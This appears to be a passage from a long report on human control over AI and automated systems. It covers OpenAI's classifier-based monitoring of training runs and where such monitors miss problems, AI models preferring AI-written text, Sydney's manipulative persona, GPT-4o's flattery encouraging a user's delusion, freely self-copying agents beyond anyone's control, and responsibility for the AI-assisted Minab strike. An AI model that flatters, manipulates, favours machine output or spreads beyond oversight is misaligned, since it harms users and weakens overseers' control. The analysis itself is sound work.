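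Here a machine carries out a person's order, but the person must first learn that something is wrong, and OpenAI relies on other models to detect it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes how classifiers monitor a model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops if staff cannot clear it in that time. 凤凰网 reports that a monitoring model can also pause a job directly when the risk looks serious enough.

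At AWS, the automation kept running until people intervened, whereas at OpenAI, work stops if nobody clears an alert. Stopping is a better default for a dangerous system, but it doesn't help when the classifiers miss a problem, because no alert goes out.

### When a machine's taste becomes the standard

An AI company can overrule its own graders, but shopping assistants and recruitment tools, which evaluate options for many separate users, are harder to overrule. Shared patterns in their evaluations can become a standard that nobody deliberately adopted.

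Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested for one such habit in *AI–AI bias*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They collected human-written descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films, and had language models write alternatives. Language models then chose between an item with a human description and one with an AI description. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because some models favoured whichever option came first. GPT-4 chose items with descriptions it had written in about 89% of cases for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. Thirteen human research assistants preferred the AI versions in 36%, 61% and 58% of cases, respectively.

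The human comparison tests whether the AI versions were simply better. For papers and films, they may have been, since people also leaned towards them. Products are the most telling case, because people preferred the human version while the model strongly preferred the AI one. Thirteen people is a small sample, though, and research assistants may not shop like everyone else. The models are also old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

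If the habit persists, a seller whose customers use AI assistants will do better with an AI-written description, even if human readers like it less. Her competitors will see this and do the same. The assistants' preference then becomes the selection criterion for descriptions, and sellers who write their own may lose business without finding out why. Customers could still read the descriptions and choose for themselves, but they use assistants to avoid doing that.

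Some arrangements look more machine-run than they are. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes Spore.fun, a project in which each AI agent has its own cryptocurrency token. An agent can produce two offspring when its token reaches a set valuation, and it "dies" if the valuation falls too low. The people who hold the tokens vote on the offspring's traits, and buyers decide what a token is worth. Chaffer and colleagues, two of whom belong to a crypto organisation, nevertheless present this as autonomous evolution. The project would come closer to machines selecting machines if trading programs did most of the buying.

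### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. (Jan Kulveit also worked on the study of AI-written descriptions.) The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and because they can't function without people. It suggests that this dependence may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The argument doesn't depend on any AI system seeking power or disobeying.

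In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. So companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies make. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose wages and therefore influence as customers. Companies that insist on close human oversight would then fall behind. People might still live well on dividends or state benefits while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

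States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. Even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out his orders, and sometimes they refuse. A government with automated police would no longer face that risk.

The argument about culture is that selection favors ideas and habits that spread well, even when they harm people. But a belief that ruined the communities holding it used to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea can also spread because they process it and pass it on easily, whatever its effect on people. AI could also produce and test variants of ideas faster than a society learns to resist the harmful ones.

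Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. The example shows a trait passing between models without a developer's decision. But it is weak evidence that AI had taken over cultural selection, because people mostly spread it themselves, presumably because they found Sydney entertaining. Developers also now usually modify their products to suppress the character. The experiment on product descriptions is better evidence, because the models' choices differed from people's.

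Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state keep the other institutions in check, for instance by taxing AI companies and supporting people who lost their wages, shifts the burden to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income just when the government stopped depending on them for tax revenue. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying.

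Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more fundamental objection on LessWrong. He doubts that people would lose power in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People with loyal and capable AI advisers could ask whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. He does worry that some people will use AI to seize power from the rest, but considers that a different problem with different remedies.

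Kulveit and colleagues maintain that a society can drift even while every AI system follows its instructions. A loyal adviser could warn a citizen that her government no longer needs her, but the warning alone would not give her any bargaining power. But she might still have a vote and a share of the wealth, because institutions can outlast the government's dependence on citizens that helped create them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Still, it suggests that people should secure their claim to the wealth from AI early, while companies and governments still need them.

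## How can real human control be told from the appearance of it?

Most systems in which software runs other software still include a person, such as the OpenAI employee whom an automated investigator pages about a suspicious training run. It is easier to confirm that she is there than to find out whether she controls anything. Organisations also have reasons to overstate such a person's control, since having someone in charge reassures the public and gives it someone to blame.

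### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats faced this problem when they discussed weapons that choose their own targets. By the mid-2010s many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but they had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

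The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to run outside and help an injured neighbour but still stay indoors. Victims of brainwashing do respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on this theory by treating a machine and the people around it as a single decision process and turning the two requirements into conditions for control.

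They called one condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and it must do so robustly, meaning it would have behaved differently if the relevant facts had been different. Their example of failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only by looking at the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A self-driving car can meet the condition if it reliably obeys the traffic rules that a public authority sets. If the car cannot cope with cyclists, engineers can improve it, or the city can give it a lane that cyclists don't use.

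The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits exactly but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The system fails the condition because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

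A commander meets both conditions if she knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants, and she knows what she is doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they regard control as necessary for good conduct but not sufficient. They also leave open whose reasons a system should track and how reliably, so two people can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is under control.

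### Causal and moral control

A drunk driver can steer, brake and accelerate, so in one sense he controls the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this causal control, the power to bring something about. But the driver doesn't have enough moral control, the ability to notice moral reasons and act on them in time. They define a control gap as a shortfall between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should at least imitate.

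A drunk driver has a control gap even on the nights when he gets home safely, because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver dazzled by the sun may kill someone without having a control gap. This makes the concept useful for oversight, because people can find a gap before an accident happens. OpenAI had a control gap with GPT-4o because it could hold the model back but had no test for deciding when to do so.

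A fully self-driving car has no driver who could restore control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore distinguish operators, who take part directly in what a system does, from "enablers" such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, and argue that enablers have a duty to close the gap in control. Enablers could turn the machine into a moral agent, which nobody knows how to do, give operators meaningful control, build in safety barriers, or restrict where the machine works, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Barriers and restrictions don't make the machine more capable, but they reduce how much control it needs. Having a person approve each decision is therefore only one remedy, and a safety barrier sometimes works better.

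### What any controller needs

In engineering, a controller, whether a person or a device, needs a goal, a measurement and a lever. A thermostat's goal might be 20 degrees. Its thermometer measures the room's temperature, and its lever is the switch that turns the boiler on and off. If any of the three is missing, the thermostat can't control the temperature, however good the other two are.

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had a goal and many controls. During an emergency, a light on their panel went out, and they concluded that a relief valve had closed. The light going out meant only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. The valve had stuck open, cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

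A controller also has to be fast enough. In a hotel shower where the water takes ten seconds to respond, a guest who turns the tap until it feels warm will scald himself, then turn it back too far and get cold water. Each correction is sensible given what he feels, but the delay makes it harmful because he is reacting to a temperature he set ten seconds ago.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby added a requirement in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which engineers call the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system can suffer D different disturbances and its controller has R different responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then:

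Number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

A controller that faces twelve kinds of failure with only three responses must accept at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, it needs at least twelve responses. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a machine's proposals has two responses and cannot correct a proposal that is nearly right.

Ashby's law of requisite variety doesn't apply to an off switch. The law assumes that the same response to different failures leads to different outcomes, and an off switch leads to the same outcome every time, in which nothing happens. This is why people can sometimes control a system they don't understand. But they lose whatever the system was doing for them, which is easy to bear with a chatbot and much harder with a power grid.

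### Five questions

The philosophers' conditions and the engineers' requirements overlap, and this report's own combination of them suggests five questions about any process of selection.

1. Who sets the selection criterion?
2. Who can see its effects?
3. Who can change it?
4. Does the change reach the outcome?
5. Does it do so in time and at a bearable cost?

The criterion serves as the controller's goal, seeing its effects is the measurement, and the power to change it is the lever. Question 4 tests for tracking, which means whether the system would behave differently if people had a reason to want it to. Question 5 covers speed and also variety, since people who have no suitable response to a failure often have to use an expensive one. The word "who" covers tracing. If one department sets the criterion, another sees the harm and a third could stop it, people are involved at every step,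 but none of them controls the result unless they talk to one another.

The table applies the questions to four cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Who sets the criterion? | Who can see its effects? | Who can change it? | Does the change reach the outcome? | In time and at a bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, partly through users' ratings | Users, within days; OpenAI had no launch test for flattery | OpenAI | Yes, because it ran every copy | Mostly; the rollback began after four days and took about one |
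| Market that charges agents per token | Whoever sets the prices, here the researchers | Anyone who checks the sums | The researchers; in a real market, perhaps no single company | Probably; agents that paid fines for mistakes became accurate | Yes in a simulation; real customers would have to pay for checking |
| Automatic trading halt | An exchange or regulator | Everyone who trades | The exchange or regulator | Yes | Usually; China suspended its faulty rule within a week |
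| Freely self-copying agents | Nobody; the environment selects | Whoever finds the copies | Nobody directly, though defenders can make the environment more hostile | Only for copies that defenders can reach | Doubtful, and more so as the copies spread |

The amount of automation in a system is a poor guide to how much control people have over it. The trading halt gives people the most control of these examples, although no person decides on any particular pause. The GPT-4o update involved far more human judgement, from testers, managers and millions of users, but it went worse because the people who could stop it were not looking for the right thing.

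One bad answer can be enough to lose control, so the answers shouldn't be averaged. The standard for a good answer also isn't fixed. Four days was probably soon enough for most people who found ChatGPT irritating, but not for someone whose delusion it was encouraging.

### Supervisors who stop checking

Governments and companies often try to ensure human control by placing a person between the machine and the outcome. Psychologists have long known that people in this position tend to follow the machine's suggestions and miss what it misses, a tendency they call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit and gave some students an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% among students without it, although both groups had the same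 instruments.

Even professionals trained to evaluate AI answers critically can let many errors through. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six answers. Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnoses, while the rest scored 85%. Because every doctor had AI advice, the trial can't show whether they would have done better without it.

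Doctors can also go wrong when they form an opinion first. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a doctor makes a mistake, the AI agrees, and the doctor stops looking. The reported rate is 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are. Having the AI explain its reasoning made little difference.

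A second opinion is more useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose a doctor and a program each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both are wrong in 20% of cases, and neither can catch the other's mistakes.

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of these algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because promising oversight made it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools and escape responsibility for them. An imperfect check may be better than none, but only if nobody drops another safeguard because of it. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suited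 the task and that the proposed oversight worked. His evidence predates today's AI models, but the results from Pakistan give no reason to relax that demand.

According to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, the person nearest to an automated system tends to take the blame after an accident, even if that person had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person shields the system and its makers from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the software drove. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded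 guilty to endangerment.

Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the boredom that sets in when a person watches a machine that rarely fails. Elish's idea implies that blaming the nearest person can end the search for other causes too early, even if that person is at fault.

### The school in Minab

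On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026), so most of what is known about the decision comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

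American commanders were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. It proposes and ranks targets and helps match weapons to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven ran Anthropic's model Claude among other tools. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

In March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command had set the strike coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the military base next door. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had the old information and did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason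 to doubt the target.

Later reports gave the software a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, military records still labelled the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended attacking it, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists, whose team had suffered cuts, did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

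An intelligence analyst had noticed the change years before, but the analyst's note was missed and computer systems did not communicate with each other, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. There were apparently more recent warnings too. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the targeting platform contained such alerts. If so, people trusted the software's recommendations but ignored its warnings, which suggests that haste mattered as much as automation bias.

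Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he believed its principle that a human makes the final decision had been followed. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military used Claude. He could reply that military procedure requires a person to approve every strike, whatever Claude did beforehand. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this.

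Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explained tracking in 2018 with the example of a method for finding out whether children are present at a target. The method must report children if they are there and not report them if they are absent. If the reports are right, the targeting process in Minab failed to track the most important fact about the building, that it had become a school, because the record described a military site both before and after the change.

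The five questions show where else control was weak. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If he is right, the military chose to reward volume. The people who could see that the site had changed were apparently not the ones who approved the target. Officers did have a working means of control, since they could have saved the school by removing it from the list. It is harder to judge whether they had enough time. A thousand targets in 24 hours comes to one every 86 seconds, or about 14 minutes each if ten teams worked around the clock. But planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war, and the Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

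### "A human makes the final decision"

Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and by Amodei's principle, if a person approved the strike, the software did not launch it alone. The principle also identifies someone who could have said no, but it doesn't address what that person knew, how long they had to decide, or whether they had information the software lacked. An officer who approves a target from an outdated record has causal control over the missile but not enough moral control. A second officer reading the same record would hardly help.

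Human decisions without AI can be just as bad, so more human judgement does not always make a decision safer. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

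Officials told The New York Times that the Minab strike was "human error" regardless of what the inquiry finds about AI, according to Futurism. That may be true, but it leaves unclear which humans were at fault. The phrase is most naturally taken to mean the officers closest to the strike, but other people decided how often to update the database, how many specialists in civilian harm to employ and how many targets to hit on the first day. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and calls for reform of the military. That makes it harder to blame a few officers for other people's decisions.

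Evidence of how carefully reviewers check recommendations would reveal more about human control than the fact that a person makes the final decision. The Pentagon could publish how often reviewers reject Maven's recommendations, but a low rate might mean either that the software is excellent or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. Airport supervisors test screeners' attention with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then count how many the screeners catch. A military could run a similar exercise by adding known schools and hospitals to a list of proposed targets and counting how many its reviewers remove.

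Checking results after a strike matters too. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that failing to do so is a bigger risk than whether a person or a machine decides, because a military that doesn't assess the effects can't tell whether its tools help. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. What militaries ask for is a selection criterion, and they can change it. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch by November 2026.

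### Whose control, and whose judgement?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that control by some people doesn't give everyone control. The commander who knowingly used an indiscriminate weapon had meaningful human control over it, but her victims did not. Likewise, a company could give excellent answers to all five questions about a chatbot designed to exploit lonely people. The phrase "human control" makes this easy to miss because it sounds as if humanity in general were in charge.

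The objection is correct, and it is a reason to ask who is in control before asking whether "humans" are. The answer matters for responsibility even when the arrangement is unjust, because people with a lot of control have fewer excuses. Whether they should have that control is a political question that depends partly on whether outsiders can make them explain themselves. In the Minab case, Americans have at least some means of doing this. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit the defence secretary's travel funds until he releases the investigation. The families in Minab have no such means. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted, more than 120 days after the strike, that the government had not directly accepted blame.

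Even a person with the power to intervene may be no check on a machine that has shaped her judgement. A reviewer who sees only the evidence that the software selects will probably agree with the software. Users may also come to judge chatbots by the habits that an earlier chatbot taught them. Those who asked OpenAI in August 2025 to bring back a warmer manner had a real preference, but the flattering model may have helped to create it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account can accommodate this objection, because it takes from Fischer and Ravizza the idea that a decision must be the person's own, which manipulation can prevent.

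The objection can't apply to everyone who relies on a machine for information. Pilots depend on instruments and doctors on laboratory tests, and we still consider them in control. Control depends on whether people can discover that the machine has misled them, which requires some evidence that doesn't come from the machine. A hospital can compare an AI's diagnoses with later biopsies, and an officer can order a new photograph of a building. A company can measure how its users are doing after several months, instead of asking whether they liked the last answer. The objection succeeds if all the evidence about a system passes through the system itself, because then nobody can see the effects of the selection criterion, no matter how many people are watching.

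## Does an unpredictable, opaque system leave nobody to blame?

If nobody can see what a system is doing, it seems unfair to blame anyone for the result. Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, developed this idea into an argument in 2004, and other philosophers have disputed its premises since.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people assign blame for ordinary objects. Someone who burns a candle too close to the curtains is to blame for the fire, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because no instructions for using a candle allow for an explosion. Either way, somebody had control over what went wrong. Matthias thought that machines that go on learning in use break this pattern, because they change the rules they follow after they leave the factory. His argument runs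 roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have control only if they can predict what it will do.
3. Neither the maker nor the user can predict what a learning machine will do.
4. So no person is to blame for what it does.
5. The machine is not a fitting target of blame either.
6. Some of the harm it does nevertheless calls for blame.
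7. So some harm calls for blame although nobody is to blame for it.

Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would make its own choices. The officer who sent it out did not pick that target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft. Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody who can fairly answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

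Today's chatbots don't fit premise 3 neatly. A model like GPT-4o stays the same between updates, so its makers can test the exact version they are about to release, even if they can't predict its answers. Few people dispute premise 5, though the philosopher Christian List has argued that some AI systems may resemble companies or states closely enough to bear a kind of responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, replies that blame makes sense only if it can affect its target, and that today's machines feel nothing, though it leaves open whether future ones might.

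### The decision to let it loose

Many critics think Matthias looked for control at the wrong moment. The handbook chapter describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver can't control the car during the seizure, but he knew about his condition and chose to drive. So premise 1, that blame requires control, is true only if control over an earlier decision counts as control. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a system it can't predict may be to blame for releasing it.

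Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame, and point out that the person to blame need not be the one who did the damage. Someone who sabotages a neighbour's car may be to blame when the neighbour crashes it miles away. Designers, manufacturers and regulators can likewise be to blame for what a machine does long after they made their decisions about it. Once earlier decisions count, many people may be responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, therefore argues that AI leaves an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap.

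The reply works only if the earlier decision was wrong. According to the handbook chapter, people who take a risk accept responsibility for what comes of it. That standard is too strict. Suppose the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had told him he could drive. He would still have taken a risk, as every driver does, but few people would blame him for the crash. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't show that a developer was wrong to release a system. How serious the risk was and what the developer did to reduce it also matter.

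The chapter also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. If an officer gives a child a gun and the child kills civilians, most people would blame the officer. Sparrow used the same comparison to support the opposite conclusion. He thought a child might act too independently for the officer to bear all the blame, yet be too young to bear it himself. Most people would probably agree with the chapter. But the officer did something terrible by arming a child, whatever happened next. Releasing a chatbot isn't wrong in itself, so the comparison makes blame look easier to trace than it is.

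Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reject premise 1. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, even if only this promise connected that person to the harm. Such a promise does create accountability, but it seems that a person can't become blameworthy by volunteering to answer for a harm. When Lord Carrington, Britain's foreign secretary, resigned in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, many people admired him for it, partly because they did not think the invasion was mainly his fault.

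### Foreseeing a kind of failure

An insurer knows that some houses will burn down this year, but not which ones. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* applies similar reasoning to premises 2 and 3, which make control depend on prediction. Anyone who uses a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon knows, or ought to know, that the car may hit a cyclist or the weapon may kill civilians. On this view, people need only foresee the kind of accident, even though Matthias is right that nobody can predict the particular one.

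How much this proves depends on how broadly we describe the kind of harm. Any developer can foresee that a model might do something harmful, and if that were enough, nearly every harm would be somebody's fault. But if the description has to be very specific, almost nothing is foreseeable, since nobody could have predicted that ChatGPT would encourage a café that served soggy cereal. A sensible test is whether the developer could have used the description to decide what to do. "It may flatter people" passes, because a developer who expects flattery can measure it, as Anthropic did from 2022. "It may do something nobody has thought of" doesn't help a developer decide what to measure, although it is a reason to release a model slowly and keep the old version ready.

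Frequent releases also make failure easier to foresee. Suppose each update has an independent 5% chance of giving a model a harmful trait that the company's tests miss. A company that ships 20 updates a year then has a 64% chance of releasing at least one bad one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Even if it did not know which update would fail, it should have expected a failure, and it is to blame if it had no way to notice and undo one.

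The handbook chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain if the consequences really were unforeseeable. An example is the experiment in which a model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers. Before researchers published this effect in 2025, a developer whose model had acquired a dangerous trait in the same way would have had a reasonable excuse.

### Harms that are nobody's fault

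Even an unforeseeable harm leaves a responsibility gap only if it calls for blame, as premise 6 says. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no such gaps, because some harms are simply accidents and the rest are indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real defect in a dangerous machine is its control gap, which is wrong because of the risk it creates, even if the machine never hurts anyone.

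If they are right, we need to explain why it so often seems that somebody must be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suspect that people imagine a human being in the machine's place. Sparrow, for instance, remarked that a person who committed such an act would immediately be charged with a war crime. But a machine without moral understanding is more like a toddler, whom nobody would blame for breaking a vase. People might still ask where the parents were, which brings back the question of indirect blame.

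Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, people have a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So if blame is fitting, there must be someone to blame, and there is no gap. One might doubt the second premise, since a man can have good reason to apologise to his late wife although he no longer can. The argument also doesn't rule out a weaker kind of gap, in which blame only *seems* fitting. Victims can be furious with nobody to be furious at, whether or not their fury is fitting. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces much of the dispute to an older one about how much such feelings should count in a theory of responsibility.

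Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges to argue that a failure can be acceptable even if nobody is to blame. Engineers sometimes take every reasonable precaution and a bridge collapses anyway. People accept this if the engineers have made the risk as low as technology allows, and Simpson and Müller would judge military robots in the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have a fair idea of what that means for a bridge, because they can calculate the loads and have studied many collapses. People agree much less about what it means for a system that its makers can't fully predict and that manufacturers, programmers and users all influence.

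### Living with the gap

Some philosophers accept Matthias's conclusion but don't see it as a problem, as the title *AI responsibility gap: not new, inevitable, unproblematic* (2025) states. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem reduces to older ones about groups, such as blame spread over many people. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that blame and punishment do as much good as people assume, with or without machines, and worries more about the people behind AI and their agendas than about its opacity. Matthias has since raised a similar concern. The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) reports that he thinks nobody can close the gap without taking on the big technology companies and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

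*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says that people can achieve some of the purposes of blame without blaming anyone. Blame helps prevent a harm from happening again, but a programmer may also do that by repairing a recruitment algorithm that ignores women's applications, without anyone being punished. Blame also affirms that the victim mattered, as a funeral does. But somebody has to be willing to spend money on the repair, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to take care. A family may also want to know why their child died, and a funeral doesn't help with that.

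Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. Early in the covid pandemic, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Whomever they chose, they failed somebody else, and Danaher thinks no calculation can remove this. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, by making it and living with the guilt, or by handing it to someone else. If a hospital leaves all such choices to a small committee, its members carry the guilt for everyone. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, explains that handing the choice to an algorithm avoids concentrating this burden on a few people. But this relieves people only if nobody has to take the blame for each decision, so they must accept a responsibility gap.

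Danaher claims only that such gaps are sometimes good, and admits that some automated systems make the burden heavier. His argument is more convincing for the choice between two patients than for the rule used to make it. Since 2018, Britain has allocated many donated livers with a formula that estimates how much each patient would gain from a transplant. The formula spares surgeons some terrible choices. But researchers found that it put younger patients at a disadvantage, partly because it estimated the benefit over only five years. The people who chose that limit were still responsible for it.

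### More than blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame, and they distinguish four responsibility gaps. Matthias described what they call a culpability gap. For example, a car might crash because of the combined effects of its driver, its software and data from other drivers, so everyone involved has a good excuse.

A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis, for instance, may be unable to tell her patient what the diagnosis is based on.

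In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from their government. Officials who decide on welfare benefits used to meet applicants and have some discretion. Software has reduced their discretion and shifted it to programmers and data analysts, whom the public never meets. Some American states hired private contractors to automate such decisions, and the contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

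An active responsibility gap exists when people who build or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that any damage to people's privacy or well-being is not her concern.

These gaps can occur separately. A company may be plainly to blame for releasing a model and still be unable to tell a user why the model gave a particular answer. Amazon's engineers could explain every step of the October 2025 outage, but it is far from obvious that any one of them was to blame.

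Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, would divide the concept differently, into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. In an epistemic responsibility gap, it is difficult to identify who is to blame. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, someone who steps in chewing gum knows that somebody dropped it but will probably never find out who. A control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed, for instance when some people can foresee a harm but only others can stop it.

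This proposal is useful because the two problems have different remedies. If the Pentagon published its investigation of the strike on the school in Minab, people might learn who was to blame, but publishing it would not change who reviews the next list of targets or how much time they have.

### Traits that appear after the release

Tracing blame to a release is easiest if the thing released stays the same, but selection may change it. In 1935, scientists working for the sugar industry released cane toads in Queensland, Australia, to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across northern Australia. The fastest toads reached new territory first and bred with one another there. Roughly seventy years later, toads at the front had longer legs, and the invasion was advancing about five times as fast as at first.

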